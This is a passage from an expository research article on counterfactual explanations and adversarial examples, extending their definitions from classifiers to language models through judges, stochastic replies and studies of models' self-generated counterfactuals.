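The paper's headline figure, a reduction in implausibility of up to 90%, comes from an artificial dataset of concentric circles. The gains on real data are smaller but mostly consistent. The new networks were also much more robust to attack. Their accuracy held up well, while the ordinary networks' accuracy sometimes fell almost to zero. Accuracy on unaltered data stayed about the same except on Give Me Some Credit, where it dropped substantially. Training with either penalty alone also helped, but using both gave the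 most consistent results.

Two features of the comparison may make the method look better than it is. Altmeyer and colleagues used the same search procedure, ECCCo, for training and for the main tests. The table also covers only searches that reached the target label. The share that did so fell from 99% to 68% on Adult and from 100% to 72% on the credit card data, so the averages leave out many of the harder cases. Altmeyer and colleagues reply that longer searches would succeed more often.

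They also didn't check whether the counterfactuals' new labels were right. A counterfactual that resembles real accepted applicants is more likely to deserve acceptance, but plausibility measures don't show how many counterfactuals don't deserve it. Running the newly trained networks through Leemann and colleagues' retry test would give that number, at least for a simulated panel.

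## Whether the definitions carry over to language models

The classifiers discussed so far have a fixed list of labels. A language model instead responds to a prompt with text, and there are too many possible texts to treat each as a label. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-word replies.

*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) gives two replies with the same meaning, "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy". If f(x) is the exact text of the reply, these are different outputs. Almost any change to a prompt changes a word somewhere in a long reply, so almost every other prompt is an alternative. The nearest alternative is probably a single character away, and finding it doesn't help explain the reply.

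### A judge that supplies the classes

The remedy is to add a judge, a person or program that sorts replies into classes. Let m(x) be the model's reply to prompt x, and let J(x, a) be the class that the judge gives to reply a. Then

f(x) = J(x, m(x))

is an ordinary classifier, and the earlier definitions apply to model and judge together. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, treat the two as one system in this way. For short answers the judge can be very simple. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, use a processing step that turns each reply into a label or a number.

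Whether a reply is correct depends on the prompt. "Canberra" is the right answer to some questions but not others. If someone asks a model to repeat a false sentence and it does, the reply is false but the model has made no mistake.

Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024), in *CELL your Model*, do without fixed classes. They look for the nearest prompt x' that satisfies

g(x, m(x), m(x')) ≥ δ

where g is a score chosen by the user, such as how strongly the new reply contradicts the old one, and δ is a threshold. They say that this generalises both contrastive explanations and adversarial attacks on classifiers. It also allows relations that hold in only one direction. If g measures how much less helpful the new reply is, x' can be an alternative to x without x being an alternative to x'. With labels this can't happen, because f(x') ≠ f(x) is symmetric. But the formula contains no true label,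 so it covers only those definitions of an attack that don't need one.

### One review and two edits

Suppose the prompt asks whether a film review is positive or negative, and the review is "The plot was dull." Distance is the number of words replaced, and ε is 2. The table gives invented replies and compares two judges, one that records which sentiment the model named and one that records whether the model was right.

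| Review | People read it as | Reply | Judged by sentiment | Judged by correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plot was dull. | negative | "Negative." | the original | the original |
| The plot was gripping. | positive | "Positive." | counterfactual, correctly classified | not an alternative |
| The plot was tedious. | negative | "Positive." | counterfactual and adversarial | counterfactual and adversarial |

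Changing "dull" to "gripping" changes the review's meaning, but changing it to "tedious" doesn't. Both edits replace one word, the fewest possible, so they tie as counterfactuals under the first judge. If the model had answered "This is a negative review" to the "tedious" version, the text of its reply would have changed but not the class, so "tedious" would not be an alternative.

Under the second judge, every review that has a right answer has the same true label, "correct", so truth proximity holds at any distance. But the "gripping" edit is no longer a counterfactual, even though it best explains why the model called the original negative. A judge of correctness is therefore enough to detect an attack, but an explanation needs a judge that sorts replies by content. Judging correctness still requires knowing what "tedious" means, and no reply counts as wrong if people don't agree on a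 review's sentiment.

### Any wrong answer or one particular answer

With a judge in place, the two kinds of adversarial example become:

- untargeted: d(x', x) < ε, the judge's class has changed, and the judge counts m(x') as a wrong answer to x'
- targeted: the same, and m(x') gives one specified wrong answer t

NIST's phrase for the untargeted case, "any other incorrect class", makes sense for free text only once a judge has supplied the classes.

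Suppose a model correctly answers "What is the capital of Australia?" A reworded version of the question is an untargeted adversarial example if the model answers it with "Sydney", "Melbourne" or "Vienna". If the attacker wanted "Sydney", only a rewording that gets that answer is a targeted adversarial example. A judge that records only "correct" or "incorrect" doesn't distinguish between these wrong answers, so a targeted definition needs finer classes. The judge also needs a rule for replies such as "I don't know" and "Sydney or Canberra".

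### When the same prompt gets different replies

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different replies. Rauba and colleagues therefore define the output as a probability distribution over replies. If we compared single replies instead, a prompt could count as an alternative to itself, at a distance of zero.

One solution is to switch off the randomness. Another is to let f(x) be the class the model gives most often. Goethals and colleagues compute a score over repeated runs and ask which words push it across a threshold. They gave GPT-2, a small early model, the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times, and a sentiment classifier rated most of the stories negative but some positive. Without "horrible", the average rating rose above zero, though many stories were still negative. The word therefore explains why the average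 was negative, but it would not be a sufficient explanation if the threshold required negative stories to be very rare.

In their definition, an explanation is a set of words such that removing all of them moves the score across the threshold, but removing only some of them does not. This rules out unnecessary changes without requiring the result to be the nearest alternative.

The number of runs matters too. One case study ran each version of a prompt ten times and looked for words whose removal left fewer than five replies in the class of interest. Suppose a ten-word prompt gives a reply in that class 60% of the time, and removing any single word doesn't change that rate. Each word still has a 17% chance of passing the test by luck, and the chance that at least one of the ten passes is about 84%.

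Comparing whole distributions has the opposite problem, because small edits to a prompt shift them. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked a Llama 3 model 168,700 times whether the statistician "RA Fisher" was great, and as many times about "R.A. Fisher". The share of "Yes" rose from 87.0% to 94.8%. (In a caption in the paper, the second question also ends differently, so the dots may not explain the whole shift.) The second question is an alternative to the first if f(x) is the distribution, but not if f(x) is the most common answer, which is "Yes" both times.

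Acharyya and colleagues address this by collecting rewordings that the user considers equivalent, and counting a new prompt as different only if its share of "Yes" replies is far from that of every collected rewording. Rauba and colleagues instead score how similar replies are in meaning, and test whether replies to the changed prompt differ from the original replies more than the original replies differ from one another. Both tests detect a change in the model's behaviour, but don't show whether the new replies are wrong.

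### Why a small ε matters less

For images, a small ε was meant to ensure that the altered picture still showed the same thing. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that replacing a cat with a dog is not an interesting attack, so researchers limited the size of the change as a proxy for visual similarity. Distances between texts, such as the number of characters edited, are a poor guide to meaning. Inserting "not" adds only four characters, including a space, but can reverse the sentiment of a review, and a complete paraphrase can preserve it.

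Some requirements also don't depend on the original prompt. If a company wants its assistant never to insult a customer, any prompt that gets an insult reveals a failure, whether or not it resembles another prompt. The right class is the same for every prompt, so it stays fixed even without a limit ε on the distance from the original. According to Rando and colleagues, researchers who study language models almost always leave the set of allowed prompts unlimited. An adversarial example is then little more than a prompt that gets a bad reply.

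This is part of their wider argument that adversarial problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate. An attack on an image classifier has a clear goal and a success rate that anyone can compute. "Harmful" text has no formal definition, so researchers ask another language model to judge it, and many of these judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as harmful. Companies also update their models without notice, which makes results hard to reproduce. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with human labels and found that they often did little better than chance on unusual replies. However, it used only replies that another judge had already flagged, which probably left out many easy cases.

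One objection that Rando and colleagues discuss is that the field has simply moved from toy problems to real ones, and could still set bounds on text, for instance by limiting edits to a sentence. They agree that real problems are worth studying, but think scientific progress needs narrow problems with formal definitions. Another objection is that preventing certain replies altogether is simpler than classifying every input correctly. They answer that the same content can take so many forms that it is hard to define what a model must never produce, or to check that it never does.

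This argument seems right for open-ended tasks, but it doesn't apply to everything a language model does. Classifying a review as positive or negative is still a two-label problem, and a limit on edits can be useful if people check that the meaning hasn't changed.

### Models asked for their own counterfactuals

A user can also ask a language model what would have changed its answer. To test this, researchers have the model answer a question, ask it to edit the input so that its answer would change, and then give it the edited input in a fresh conversation. If the answer stays the same, the edited input isn't an alternative, let alone a counterfactual.

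Dehghanighobadi and colleagues tested seven models in this way. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues tested another seven in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), and Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues tested ten in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026). The ranges in the table run from the worst model to the best on each measure, and the figures for income are averages. "Amount edited" is the number of edits divided by the length of the longer text.

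| Study | Task | Answer changed as intended | Nearness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dehghanighobadi and colleagues | film reviews | 42–99% | 42–80% edited |
| Dehghanighobadi and colleagues | maths problems | 0–13% | too few successes to compare |
| Mayne and colleagues | income, any edit | 97% | nearest alternative found 9% of the time |
| Mayne and colleagues | income, smallest edit | 36% | nearest alternative found 18% of the time |
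| Kalyvas and colleagues | film reviews | 3–94% | 12–50% edited |
| Kalyvas and colleagues | whether one sentence follows from another | 21–95% | 17–27% edited |

One of the maths problems has the answer 16, and the model had to edit it so that its own answer would be 25. It changed 2 pounds of jelly beans to 3, which makes the right answer 22, and then answered 26. Changing the amount to 3.5 pounds would have made the right answer 25. Models did much better at maths when the earlier conversation was still in the context, and one model's success rate rose from 0% to 86%. A model can therefore give two different answers to the same edited problem, so x has to include the whole conversation.

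#### How near the edits were

Only Mayne and colleagues could measure nearness exactly. They used descriptions with two to four features, such as age and education, and asked each model for its prediction on every possible combination, up to 1,936 in all, so they could look up the nearest alternative. Across their three tasks, models that were free to make any edit found it 2.89% of the time. Asked to raise a house's predicted price above $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 returned the largest house the data allowed in 46% of cases. Such a house is an alternative, but it shows almost nothing about where the boundary lies.

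When asked for the smallest edit that would change their answer, the models found the nearest alternative 14.9% of the time, but most of their edits were now too small to change the answer. o3 could always pick out the nearest of four candidates, so misunderstanding the distance doesn't explain its failures. For one model, 91.4% of failed edits failed under all 50 rewordings of the prediction question, so an unstable boundary wasn't the main cause. Another model made no attempt to predict its own answers in 30 written reasoning traces, and telling it to do so raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

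Kalyvas and colleagues found that larger models succeeded more often, by about 12 percentage points for each doubling in size. Their measure of closeness includes failed edits, so a model can score well by changing very little. When they asked the smallest Llama model to name the important words before editing film reviews, it changed only 17% of the text on average, but its answer changed just 3.5% of the time. All the models in the table came out in 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better.

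#### Whether the new answers were right

These success rates count changed answers without checking whether the new ones were right, so they don't separate correctly classified counterfactuals from adversarial examples. In one of Kalyvas and colleagues' illustrations, a model has to decide whether "A dog is chasing a ball across a grassy field" follows from "An animal is running outside". It wrongly answers yes, then changes "animal" to "cat" and rightly answers no. Because the new answer is right, the edited input isn't an adversarial example.

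#### Training models to predict themselves

Mayne and colleagues suspect that models do badly because ordinary training never rewards them for predicting their own behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes training that does, using the results of experiments in which researchers edited prompts and recorded how the model's behaviour changed. Both trained models then did substantially better than the original on a different kind of test, where researchers plant a hint in the prompt. The training teaches a model to predict a given edit's effect, but the model would still have to search for the nearest edit that works.
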